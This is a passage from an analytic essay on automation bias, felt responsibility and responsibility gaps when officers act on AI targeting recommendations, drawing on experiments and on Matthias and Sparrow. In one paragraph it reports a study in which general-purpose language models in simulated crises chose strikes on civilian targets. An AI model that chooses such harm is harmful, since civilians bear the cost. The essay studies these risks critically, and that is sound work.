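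Participants in both versions were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so they were not simply copying the robot. Even so, when the robot disagreed with them, they changed their decision on whether to fire more than 60 per cent of the time.

### Is a machine more persuasive than a person?

Automation bias might be the same deference people ordinarily show a colleague. At West Point, cadets changed their answers only slightly more often for the AI than for the human analyst, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the online drone experiment, people changed their minds in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine that gave its advice in a text box, close to the 67.9 per cent for a humanoid robot that talked and gestured.

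In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for much longer, three months. The adviser, a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21, helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets in a simulated command centre. The cadets then faced a fictional war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. The five options ran from saving all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths in total, to saving all the soldiers, with about 4 million.

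After each cadet had chosen, the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer, including 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians, even though more people would die overall. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed their answer again, and 16 ended with their original choice.

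The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so changing one's mind was not an error in the way that misidentifying an aircraft is. It is still troubling that the advice moved people so easily, since it added no facts. But every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order. Some may have followed the latest advice, while others may have been glad of permission to return to their own view. The researchers also had no group that answered three times without advice, which would have shown how many people change their minds anyway. With only 21 cadets in the group advised by a human, the study could have missed a modest difference between the influence of robot and human advisers.

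The cadets expressed more suspicion of the robot in their explanations than they showed in their choices. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Others called it useful for intelligence but not for moral advice. As a group, though, cadets advised by a robot changed their choices as often as those advised by a human.

### Saying one trusts a system and knowing when to

Surveys of trust are therefore weak evidence of what officers will do with a recommendation. The best survey of senior officers is in Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). In October 2023 he questioned officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, a group from which the military will draw generals and admirals. Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology, and rated their trust in the technology. Nine features of the scenarios varied at random, including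 precision, human control, civilian deaths and regulation.

On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust averaged 0.68 when humans shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 with the largest number of civilian deaths. International regulation raised trust, but use of the same technology by China or Russia made little difference. In an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (2024), Lushenko wrote that service members question the merits of teaming humans with machines. The published ratings show milder doubt, with most averages above the middle of the scale.

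These preferences are sensible, but officers knew from the scenarios how precise each system was. In practice, an officer has to judge that herself or rely on what someone tells her. At West Point, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But in their experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so relying on it did not help the cadets.

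Watching a system at work may not help people judge it either. *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) summarises an experiment with a game in which a spacecraft must land within a time limit. Participants watched the beginning of recorded landings and predicted whether each would succeed. They were right 68 per cent of the time when a human expert was flying and 58 per cent when an AI was. They took longer over the AI's landings and did not realise that they were worse at predicting them. The game is very different from targeting, but it shows that a supervisor who must step in before a machine fails may not recognise the signs of failure.

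A run of good advice can make an officer even less careful. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), ten participants said they came to rely on the AI more because it had agreed with them in the first few rounds. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies.

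### A thousand nominations

An example with invented numbers shows how these tendencies could add up in a headquarters. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 men as targets, 100 of whom are civilians. One reviewer checks each file and catches more mistakes when she has more time. To keep the sums simple, assume she never rejects a correct nomination.

| Review time for each man | Chance of catching a mistake | Civilians wrongly approved | Total review time |
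|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 85% | 15 | 500 hours |
| 10 minutes | 70% | 30 | 167 hours |
| 2 minutes | 40% | 60 | 33 hours |
| 20 seconds | 10% | 90 | 6 hours |

Cutting each review from ten minutes to 20 seconds saves about 160 hours and adds 60 wrongful approvals. The harm grows if the headquarters uses the saved time to process more names. Reviewers who spend 20 seconds on each man can review 6,000 men in 33 hours, the time that two-minute reviews of 1,000 men would take. The list then contains 600 civilians, and the reviewers approve 540 of them instead of 60.

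More accurate software does not necessarily reduce the number of civilians approved as targets. Suppose an update halves the error rate to 5 per cent, so that 50 of the 1,000 men are civilians. If reviewers come to trust the system and their chance of catching a mistake falls from 70 to 20 per cent, they approve 40 civilians, ten more than before.

A second reviewer helps only if she can catch what her colleague misses. If each two-minute review has a 40 per cent chance of catching a mistake, one review would leave 60 civilians on the list and two independent reviews would leave 36. But if both reviewers read the same folder with the same outdated label, they will tend to miss the same people, and the number will stay close to 60.

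Algorithm aversion also does harm, because it leads reviewers to reject correct nominations. A reviewer who rejects one in ten of 900 correct nominations removes 90 real fighters from the list, some of whom may go on to kill soldiers or civilians on her own side. A commander who sees those deaths more clearly than the wrongful approvals has a reason to press reviewers to approve nominations.

The table's figures for the chance of catching a mistake are guesses, and research on time pressure does not provide better ones. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), people made estimates from pathology images and then revised them with an AI's advice, sometimes with a countdown running. The results suggest that about 56 per cent of the original gap between a person's estimate and the AI's remained under time pressure, compared with 65 per cent without it. Hurried participants seem to have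 moved further towards the AI's estimate, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* argues that a time limit could encourage people to rely on AI as an easy way to cope, but also describes how other kinds of pressure can make people more careful.

### Making reviewers check, and what it costs

Training is the remedy governments mention most readily. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training that helps personnel understand a system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias. Training does not make each decision take longer. The West Point results are encouraging, but they come from comparing cadets with civilians. Assigning some cadets to training and others to none would show much more clearly whether the courses work.

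Other measures make people think before they accept advice, such as requiring a period of deliberation first or showing the AI's answer only on request. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. Holbrook and colleagues recommend trying it for life-or-death decisions, citing an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which it reduced overtrust among people using AI to plan healthy meals.

Making officers commit to an answer before they see the machine's may not be enough to stop them from deferring to it. Participants in the drone experiment committed first and still reversed most of their answers when the robot's answer differed. The measure is more likely to work when the officer has her own evidence to go back to. Spending two minutes on an independent judgement of each of 1,000 nominations would also add 33 hours of work before anyone looked at the AI's scores.

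Christen and colleagues would go further and have the human decide first. The AI would supply information but no recommendation, and would object only if it detected a likely mistake. An officer would then have to find targets without a ranked list, which would give up much of the speed that makes militaries want these systems. The AI's objection could also mislead her, as the robot's disagreement misled the drone participants.

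Withholding recommendations can also make decisions worse. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports an experiment on medical emergencies in which recommendations improved people's decisions, although the researchers worried about the effect on their sense of agency and on teamwork. The researchers also warn that a person loses some authority if disagreeing with the AI is harder than agreeing, for instance because she could be liable for overriding it. A targeting system has this problem if an officer must write a paragraph to reject a proposed target but can approve one with a click. Requiring a short reason for both would remove the imbalance but slow approvals.

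On-screen explanations are a less certain remedy. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which concludes that the most effective designs make users think critically about an output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For the warehouse, a button that opens yesterday's drone video would fit the review's advice better than another paragraph on why the building looks military.

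A headquarters that doesn't have time to review every recommendation at length could reserve long reviews for some of them. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes a scheme that gives people more time when the AI is less confident and tells them why. This limits the total delay, but the AI's confident mistakes get the least scrutiny. For example, a building might get a high confidence score and a quick review because its database entry is unambiguous, even though the entry is old. Allocating time by the age of the evidence and the number of people at risk would guard against this better than allocating it by the AI's confidence alone.

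Switching the system off temporarily may not restore independent judgement at once. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same errors as the AI after the researchers took it away. These errors did not decline as participants continued unaided, and they spread to ambiguous cases. New analysts may therefore need to learn to read images without the software first, so that they have their own standard to compare it with.

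Measurements of how much these steps slow real targeting staff, or how many mistakes they catch, are hard to find. A force could obtain both in exercises by planting known errors among the nominations, such as a school with an outdated military label, and recording how many its reviewers find at different speeds. Some of the errors should be ones the system gives no warning about, since the West Point and drone experiments did not test for omissions. The exercises should also include correct nominations that look doubtful, so that reviewers can't score well by rejecting everything.

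## Do people who act on a machine's advice feel less responsible, and are they blamed less?

Whether officers catch a system's mistakes may depend partly on whether they regard the strike as their own act. Psychologists have measured how responsible people feel for harm they help cause and how much others blame them. Their studies have mostly used students, online volunteers and invented cases rather than targeting staff.

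### One button or six

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 online volunteers to oversee a simulated self-flying delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather. After each one, they had seven seconds to pick one of up to six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

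In the last round, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with a single action felt clearly less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. People with one action also gave lower ratings for control (how much they had done to cause the crash) and knowledge (how well they understood it).

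Faas and colleagues conclude that removing options need not weaken felt responsibility as long as a meaningful choice remains, but their results allow another explanation. In the first nine rounds, people with only one available action made the best decisions, because the AI had left them the right one. The other three groups did worse and, again, did not differ significantly from one another. They had probably crashed more drones through their own mistakes before the last round, and the question about "the crash" may have reminded them of those earlier crashes.

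An officer who can only approve or reject a proposed target is in almost the same position as the participants who were given only one action, since they could also reject it. But participants rejected the action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, and doing so did not save the drone, whereas rejecting the strike on the warehouse would save the patients in the clinic upstairs. The finding therefore applies best to a headquarters where rejecting a target has no real effect, for instance because another officer will approve it an hour later.

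It also suggests an easy way to make officers feel responsible without giving them more control. A designer could show two decoy depots next to the warehouse, neither a sensible target, so that approving the strike felt like a choice. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. In their last round, people with six available actions had no more power to prevent the crash than people with one, but felt more responsible for it.

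The drone results may not apply to targeting. The volunteers had no training, no one was hurt, and the researchers measured felt responsibility with a single question. A crash is also an accident, whereas the commander approved the explosion at the warehouse. She might find it harder to disown an outcome she intended, or easier if her superiors had told her to bring it about.

### Timing a tone

People who rate their own responsibility may give the answer that makes them look good. Many psychologists therefore use an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own action and its effects. A participant presses a key, hears a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain made their finger move. Researchers call this effect intentional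 or temporal binding, and take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, used the measure to test whether agency passes from the person who obeys to the person who commands. Thirty-six women worked in groups of three, taking turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could press one key to give the victim a real and painful electric shock, or another key that gave no shock. The agent earned five cents for each shock, and the commander earned the same for each shock she had ordered. In half the rounds the agent chose freely while the commander watched, and in the other half she followed the commander's orders.

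| Role | Stated responsibility | Average estimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, choosing freely | 89% | 437 ms |
| Agent, under orders | 41% | 487 ms |
| Commander, giving orders | 81.5% | 477 ms |
| Commander, only watching | no figure | 475 ms |

What participants said about their responsibility fits the usual idea of a chain of command, in which the person who gives the order answers for it, but their time estimates do not. On this measure, neither the agent nor the commander felt that she had caused an ordered shock. Agents judged the delay to be 50 milliseconds longer under orders, and commanders gave almost the same estimate whether they gave the order or merely watched.

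The commanders may have felt little agency because they did not press a key. In a second experiment with 33 women, commanders sent their orders by pressing a key and estimated the time from their own keypress to the tone. Their estimates still did not depend on whether the agent had to obey, but they rated their responsibility at 90 per cent when the agent had to obey and 42 per cent when she could ignore the order.

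In another condition, a computer showed the agent one of two orders at random, whatever the commander had chosen. The order matched her choice half the time, and she knew that the match was random. Commanders still put their responsibility at 64 per cent. Like the drone overseers with several useless buttons, they felt responsible for something they could not influence.

### What the estimates measure

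Critics doubt that a shorter estimate of the delay between an action and its effect shows a stronger sense of agency. According to *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, people also perceive the delay as shorter when they watch someone else act. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites experiments that found a similar amount of this shortening, called temporal binding, when nobody intended the action or its effect, and attributes binding to people's inferences about cause. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* also describes research that ties binding to causation rather than intention.

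The indirect measure may not match what people report, either. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* compared time estimates with questionnaire answers from about 80 people, roughly half of them patients, and found no significant correlation.

If the critics are right, an agent's longer time estimate under orders may mean only that she sees the order, as well as her own action, as a cause of the shock. She could still feel terrible about it. The commanders' estimates are even weaker evidence, because the interval they judged in the second experiment included the agent's reaction time. People asked how responsible they feel tend to give respectable answers, but the question is at least directly about responsibility.

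### Soldiers under orders

Officers might react differently from civilians because they spend years learning both to obey and to command. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, gave the shock task to pairs of men, half of them first-year cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy and half civilian students. This time an experimenter gave the orders. As in earlier experiments, the civilians' estimates were shorter when they chose freely than when they followed orders, but the cadets' estimates were about the same in both cases. It made no difference whether an army captain in uniform or a civilian scientist gave the orders.

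The researchers then tested 28 junior cadets, 27 privates and 30 senior cadets, who had about five years of officer training. Only the senior cadets showed the civilian pattern. Caspar and colleagues suggest that officer training, which teaches people to take responsibility for their own actions and those of their troops, may restore a sense of agency that routine obedience reduces.

However, they compared different people at one time rather than following the same people through their careers. The senior cadets also had master's degrees, while the privates needed only an elementary school certificate. Selection seems a less likely explanation, because the junior cadets who stayed in the military had shown less agency than those who left.

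Even if training is the cause, it may not help much with targeting. The senior cadets' time estimates differed significantly from the privates' when participants could choose freely, but not when they were under orders. An officer who treats the list on her screen as an order might therefore benefit little from having learned to feel responsible for her free choices.

Refusing an order may not fully restore a soldier's sense of agency. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, told 53 Belgian officer cadets and 56 civilians that they were free to ignore orders to shock someone. The cadets refused less often than the civilians, and when they refused to cause harm, their time estimates suggested a weaker sense of agency. Cadets who refused often gave moral reasons or mentioned guilt and sadness. The money cadets earned for each shock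 went to charity, because they may not earn extra income during working hours, and this could have made obeying slightly easier to justify.

### Does a recommendation feel like an order?

In all these experiments a human gave the orders, whereas an officer is free to refuse a software recommendation, at least on paper. Researchers at the same Belgian academy have come closest to testing the effect of an AI. In their preprint, *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, cadets play drone operators who must decide whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. The published version, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), reports that cadets said they felt less responsible when they worked with either of two AIs. The AI's behaviour also influenced their decisions.

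The cadets' time estimates suggested a stronger sense of agency in the rounds that posed a moral conflict. This is consistent with the drop in stated responsibility, because the first result compares kinds of decision and the second compares deciding with and without an AI. A cadet could feel more involved in a hard decision than in an easy one and still feel less responsible for it than if she had decided alone.

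This is better evidence about officers than the delivery-drone experiment, since the participants were future officers and the imagined harm was to civilians. A lower rating is harder to interpret, because a cadet may honestly believe that the people who built the AI share the responsibility, or she may be using the AI as an excuse, which would be moral disengagement.

The same group's *Fire! Do Not Fire!* tested a battlefield simulation for studying how a system's autonomy affects such decisions. The preprint version claimed little more than that the method was suitable for further research. In *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026) list a shift of responsibility among the risks of autonomous systems and cite their own experiments in support. Other laboratories would need to repeat the work before anyone could say how large the shift is in a working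 headquarters.

The way a system presents itself may also affect how much blame people accept. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, had 31 people guide aircraft past enemy fire in a simple game, with advice from an AI teammate. The teammate wore one, two or three stars, and the player always had two. Players accepted more of the blame for failures when the teammate looked human and ranked below them. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an officer might feel more responsible if the software seemed like a junior assistant than if it seemed to carry the authority of headquarters.

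Some people may turn to a machine because they expect it to relieve them of responsibility. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who had to share money with a stranger could involve an AI in the decision, and those who did gave significantly less. They also tended to see the AI as more responsible, although they may have formed that view after using it. Generous people were more likely than selfish ones to involve the AI, perhaps because they had more guilt to relieve. In the military, more senior people usually decide whether a targeting officer uses the software, and none of these experiments measured how those senior people feel.

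### Who gets the blame when a machine commits a war crime

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany to judge a story based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. A general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. The pilot was an experienced human in half the versions and an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions" in the other half.

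Respondents thought the bombing equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, by 0.6 to 1.2 standard deviations depending on the country. But in the United States and Germany, the AI's average rating for moral responsibility was still above the middle of the scale, even though respondents were asked separately about causing the deaths.

In all three countries, respondents held the general more responsible for a crime committed by the AI he sent than for one committed by a human pilot. The difference was about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. When Kneer and Christen averaged the responsibility ratings for the general and the pilot, they found no significant difference between the all-human team and the team with an AI.

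This average can hide a fall in the responsibility that people assign to humans. Suppose, with invented ratings, that the human pilot gets 6 and his general 4, while the AI pilot gets 5 and its general 5. Both teams average 5, but the humans' ratings total 10 in the all-human team and only 5 in the other. The remaining 5 points go to a machine, which nobody can usefully reprimand or put on trial. The AI pilot's general still gets a lower rating than the human pilot, as in the study.

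An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found that decision-makers escaped punishment more easily if they delegated a task to a machine than if they delegated it to a person. Kneer and Christen call this consistent with their own result, because their respondents held a general who used an AI pilot less responsible than a human pilot. But that compares a general with a pilot. It is a closer match to compare a general who sends a machine with a general who sends a person, and respondents blamed the general who sent the machine more.

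The difference may come from the story used. A human pilot who deliberately kills surrendering soldiers is such an obvious culprit that he draws blame away from the general who sent him. When there is no such culprit, as when a subordinate makes an honest mistake, delegating to a person may protect the superior from blame much less. The results may also differ because Feier and colleagues studied punishment, while Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility, and people may think a man responsible without wanting to punish him.

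Neither experiment reproduces AI decision support. The general in the story does not approve the attack on the soldiers, and learns of it too late. People might blame an officer more than the general if she had approved a particular target. But they might be more lenient if she had relied on a system that her superiors told her to use.

### What people expect of the human in charge

How much people blame an officer also depends on whether she went along with the strike or stopped it. Gall and Stanton describe an experiment in which a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent must launch or cancel a strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but endanger a child. Participants blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the artificial agents about equally for either decision. The experimenters suggested that people see a human pilot as part of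 a social structure and are less inclined to see an AI that way.

If superiors think like these participants, an officer has a reason to approve doubtful targets, because her superiors would blame her less for a wrongful approval than for a refusal that let an attack happen, whatever the software had advised.

In *The presence of automation enhances deontological considerations in moral judgments*, 1,811 participants judged drivers who could not avoid harming someone. Participants judged drivers of ordinary cars by whether they had minimised the harm, but judged people monitoring a self-driving car by whether they had stepped in, and looked more favourably on those who had. Observers may thus expect a pilot to complete a mission but a supervisor to interrupt a machine. An officer who approves targets in Maven does some of both, so a commander could affect how others judge her refusals to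 approve targets by describing her job as checking the system rather than clearing the list.

Describing the software differently can also change how people assign responsibility for harm. Lo Bue and colleagues summarise an experiment by Petersen and Almor, who varied whether a text said "Dr. AI advised" or that someone had used an AI system to advise. The wording had a stronger effect on people with little experience of such systems. A headline saying that AI chose a school as a target could have a similar effect on readers who have never used targeting software.

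### Feeling, blame and actual responsibility

The experiments give no reason to expect that people are blamed less whenever they feel less responsible. Cadets who worked with an AI said they felt less responsible, but respondents in three countries held a general more responsible for sending a machine. An officer could approve a strike believing that she shares responsibility with the system, then learn during an inquiry that everyone else places it on her. If the findings of Feier and colleagues apply instead, she could feel fully responsible for a decision and still escape its consequences. None of these experiments measured both how responsible people felt and how outsiders judged those same people, so the size of any mismatch is unknown.

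People can be mistaken both in how responsible they feel and in how much they blame others, so neither measure shows who is in fact responsible. Drone overseers felt responsible for a crash they could not have prevented, and commanders claimed nearly two-thirds of the responsibility for an order that a computer had picked at random. Respondents assigned moral responsibility to an aircraft's software, which most philosophers consider a mistake. If the commander had time to watch the video of the warehouse but never opened it, being reassured by the "86" on her screen does not make her any less to blame.

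Her feelings could still affect what she does before the strike. It is plausible that an officer who regards the decision as her own would be more likely to open the video, but the shock experiments on soldiers do not establish this. Caspar and colleagues wanted to test whether a strong sense of agency helps people resist illegitimate orders, but they could not because hardly anyone disobeyed.

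## Is anyone morally responsible for a wrongful strike that AI helped to choose?

Neither an officer's feelings nor other people's blame settles whether she is to blame for a wrongful strike. Some philosophers argue that certain strikes would leave a responsibility gap, in which a machine contributes to a wrongful harm and it would be unfair to hold any human responsible for it.

The argument grew out of two papers on machines that act without a human's approval. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) wrote about machines that keep learning while in use, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) made a similar case about autonomous weapons. Their combined reasoning is as follows.

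1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew, or could have known, the facts that mattered.
2. The people who build a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. The commander who sends it into action cannot do so either.
4. The machine itself is not a fit subject of blame.
5. So when such a machine kills wrongfully, there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.
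6. A war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it.
7. So it is wrong to fight with such machines.

Only Sparrow takes the last two steps. Matthias thought giving up learning machines was unrealistic, and wanted to find another way, in morality and law, to deal with the harm they do.

### Programmer, commander and machine

Matthias argues that the manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the user, because the user can learn from it what the machine will do. The owner is responsible if a candle burns down a house during normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its behaviour as it learns. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from its own pictures which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The programmer can reply that the program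 was sound and that the mistake came from what the vehicle learned after it landed.

Sparrow adds that programmers who warn buyers about a weapon's limits have passed the risk on to the buyers. He also thinks that the more a weapon decides for itself, the more blaming its makers resembles blaming parents for what their adult children do.

That seems to leave the commander as the person responsible. When she orders artillery fire, she accepts that some shells will land off target, and she is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks this is the right way to treat existing weapons. He argues that holding her responsible becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because her orders then influence what it does but don't determine it.

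Sparrow argues that blaming a machine makes sense only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering. If an autonomous aircraft bombed surrendering soldiers, the army could destroy it, but the soldiers' relatives would hardly regard that as justice unless the aircraft suffered in a way that could move them to pity. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a moral person at risk. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not control but are too young to be held responsible for those choices.

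His premise about just war rests on respect for the enemy. He argues that an army owes the people it kills at least this much: someone must take responsibility for the decision, and the families of the dead are entitled to know who that was and what the reasons were. He accepts that wars also contain accidents for which nobody is to blame, so he rules out a weapon only if it *typically* leaves nobody responsible.

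### What changes when an officer approves

The claim that machines cannot be blamed also applies to software that only recommends targets, because a program that ranks targets is even further from being a person than Sparrow's imagined aircraft.

The claim about the builders is only partly true. Engineers cannot predict how a vision model will label the next image. But if the model stays fixed between updates, then unlike the Mars vehicle, it does not learn in the field, so engineers can test the exact version that officers will use and measure how often it fails in snow, for example.

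An officer's approval makes the most difference to the claim about the commander, because nobody dies unless she accepts the recommendation, and she chooses the particular target. Sparrow agreed that human approval would avoid his dilemma for a while, although he expected the pace of combat to push people out of the decision. He also saw that a version of the problem would remain, as with a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. He asked whether the pilot is still responsible if he relies on an icon that is wrong.

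Moral responsibility for the strike depends on whether the pilot could have checked the AI's choice of target. According to Matthias, a person cannot supervise a machine that has information the person lacks, or one that works too fast and with too many variables for a person to follow. He also rejects the idea that an expert could verify each result. He gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, which nobody would need if an expert were available to check every diagnosis.

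The parallel is imperfect because armies have trained analysts. But officers in Gaza described looking at a name on Lavender's list for 20 seconds, which does not replace an analyst's research. An officer's approval therefore closes the responsibility gap only if she could realistically have discovered that the recommendation was wrong, or knew enough about the system's errors to answer for relying on it.

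### Answering for a known risk

The simplest reply to the gap argument is that a commander who uses a system she knows makes mistakes is responsible for those mistakes, because she could have prevented them by not using it.

Matthias rejects this kind of answer in a footnote. He writes that knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a given lift will work, so the statistic does not help assign responsibility. That standard seems too strict. A surgeon cannot predict which patient will bleed, but she knows enough about the odds to answer for the decision to operate. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the even plainer case of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person has chosen to rely on chance, and so cannot escape blame by pointing to the coin toss.

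The reply works only for risks that the commander knew about or should have known about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has been told the software mislabels one building in 100, but its makers know that it mislabels one in five in snow. She approves 50 strikes in snow, expecting at most one mistake, and there are about ten. She is responsible for accepting a risk of 1 per cent. Unless she had reason to ask about snow, most of the responsibility for the additional deaths lies with whoever knew about the higher error rate and did not tell her.

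Even an officer who knew the odds of a wrongful strike may not deserve blame if the risk was reasonable and she took proper care, though she may still owe the victims' families an explanation.

Whoever chooses the software also takes a risk on other people's behalf. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 simulated crises in which three now-superseded general-purpose language models chose military actions. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. Nobody had adapted these models for military use, so the results are weak evidence about Maven. But an official who had results like these for two products and bought the worse one could not excuse its mistakes as unforeseeable.

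### Ignorance that an officer could have avoided

An officer who did not know who was in a building has a weaker excuse if she is to blame for not knowing. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance.

Philosophers often use the example of a drunk driver to explain how someone can be responsible for harm he could not prevent at the time. At the moment of the crash he can no longer control the car, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this as tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice. An officer who approves a strike without opening the drone video is in a similar position. She does not know about the civilians in the video because she passed up the chance to find out.

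They apply the same idea to airline pilots who rely on a collision-avoidance system. Before a pilot depends on the system, he should check that it will leave him able to do his duty, or have someone check for him. If he does neither and the system later prevents him from avoiding a collision, he is responsible because he skipped the check. But he cannot inspect every circuit himself, so if he took reasonable care and an engineer or inspector did not, the engineer or inspector is responsible. Designers must build the system so that users can check it without undue difficulty.

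The officer may not have opened the video because it never occurred to her that it might matter. If blame always required knowingly doing wrong at some earlier point, most careless people would escape it. The usual standard is what a reasonable officer in her position would have done, whether or not she noticed her own carelessness. It applies only if she had access to the video and time to watch it.

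The officer who approved the target at Minab may never have seen the reported warnings to re-verify the intelligence. If so, someone could have prevented her ignorance, but she may not have been able to do so herself.

The same reasoning applies to lack of time. If a general's demand for more strikes left an officer 20 seconds for each target, her ignorance is partly his doing. She may still be to blame for failing to object, depending on what she would have risked by objecting and whether anyone would have listened.

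### Five people and one strike

The strike that killed patients in the clinic above the warehouse shows how these conditions apply to different people. An old database label, counted twice, had inflated the building's score, and the commander approved the strike without opening the video.

Judging the people involved requires some more invented facts. The last minute of the video shows people queuing at the clinic door. The general has ordered 60 strikes a day, but the commander could have spent another ten minutes on this one. The lawyer read only the written summary. The analyst knew how old the database label was and noted it in a field that the commander's screen does not display. An engineer at the software company knew that the ranking treats copied reports as independent evidence, and left the fault for a later update.

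| Person | Control | Knowledge | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Could have fixed the ranking or warned its users, but could not stop this strike | Knew of the fault, not of this building | For leaving a dangerous fault in place |
| Analyst | Could have refused to nominate the building | Knew that the label was old | For nominating it without making sure that someone read his warning |
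| Lawyer | Could have asked for the video and advised against the strike | Did not know of the clinic but could have found out | For careless advice |
| Commander | Could have refused, waited or picked another depot | Did not know of the clinic but had the video in the folder | For the decision to strike this building |
| General | Set the pace and could have changed it | Knew how little time it left for checks | For making this kind of mistake more likely |

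There is no gap here. All five are responsible for something, and the commander most directly for these deaths.

Changing enough facts of the case would create a responsibility gap. If the clinic had been closed on the day of the filming, so that the video showed nothing unusual, the commander and the lawyer would have a much better excuse. If the system had also dropped the label's date before the analyst saw it, he would be excused too. The engineer and the general would still be to blame, because the engineer knew of the fault and the general knew what haste would do. Excusing them as well would require that the engineer had tested the ranking properly without finding the fault, and that the general had allowed ample time.

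In that final version everybody took reasonable care and the patients died anyway. Matthias describes a similar case that involves no learning machine. A technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because the radio signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, and society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost. A responsibility gap of this kind can occur in war, but in the warehouse case it arose only when all five people had an excuse. Although an invented example cannot show how often that happens, it does show why an investigator should not declare a gap after excusing only the officer who pressed the button.

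### What AI adds to the problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands, and armies faced it long before they used computers.

A significant risk of error can arise even when everyone is careful. Suppose five people handle a target folder and each has a 3 per cent chance of introducing a serious mistake, which is reasonable for the work each does. If the mistakes are independent, about 14 per cent of folders will contain at least one. Nobody chose that risk, and possibly none of the five knows of it, but whoever designed the procedure could have calculated it.

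One reply to the gap argument is therefore to hold the organisation responsible. An army has policies, information and the power to change its procedures, and it can owe victims an explanation or compensation. But blaming the army may allow its members to escape blame. The Nuremberg tribunal said in 1946 that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". Blaming the army is still compatible with blaming individuals. An army can be responsible for a procedure that gets 14 per cent of folders wrong, and the general who knew that figure and kept the procedure is responsible too.

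Several people can each be fully responsible for the same act, as when two officers must both turn a key to launch a missile. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, makes a similar reply to Sparrow, arguing that the military chain of command already provides a way to distribute responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. This works if the people in the chain had some control and knowledge, but it cannot create blame if every one of them has a complete excuse.

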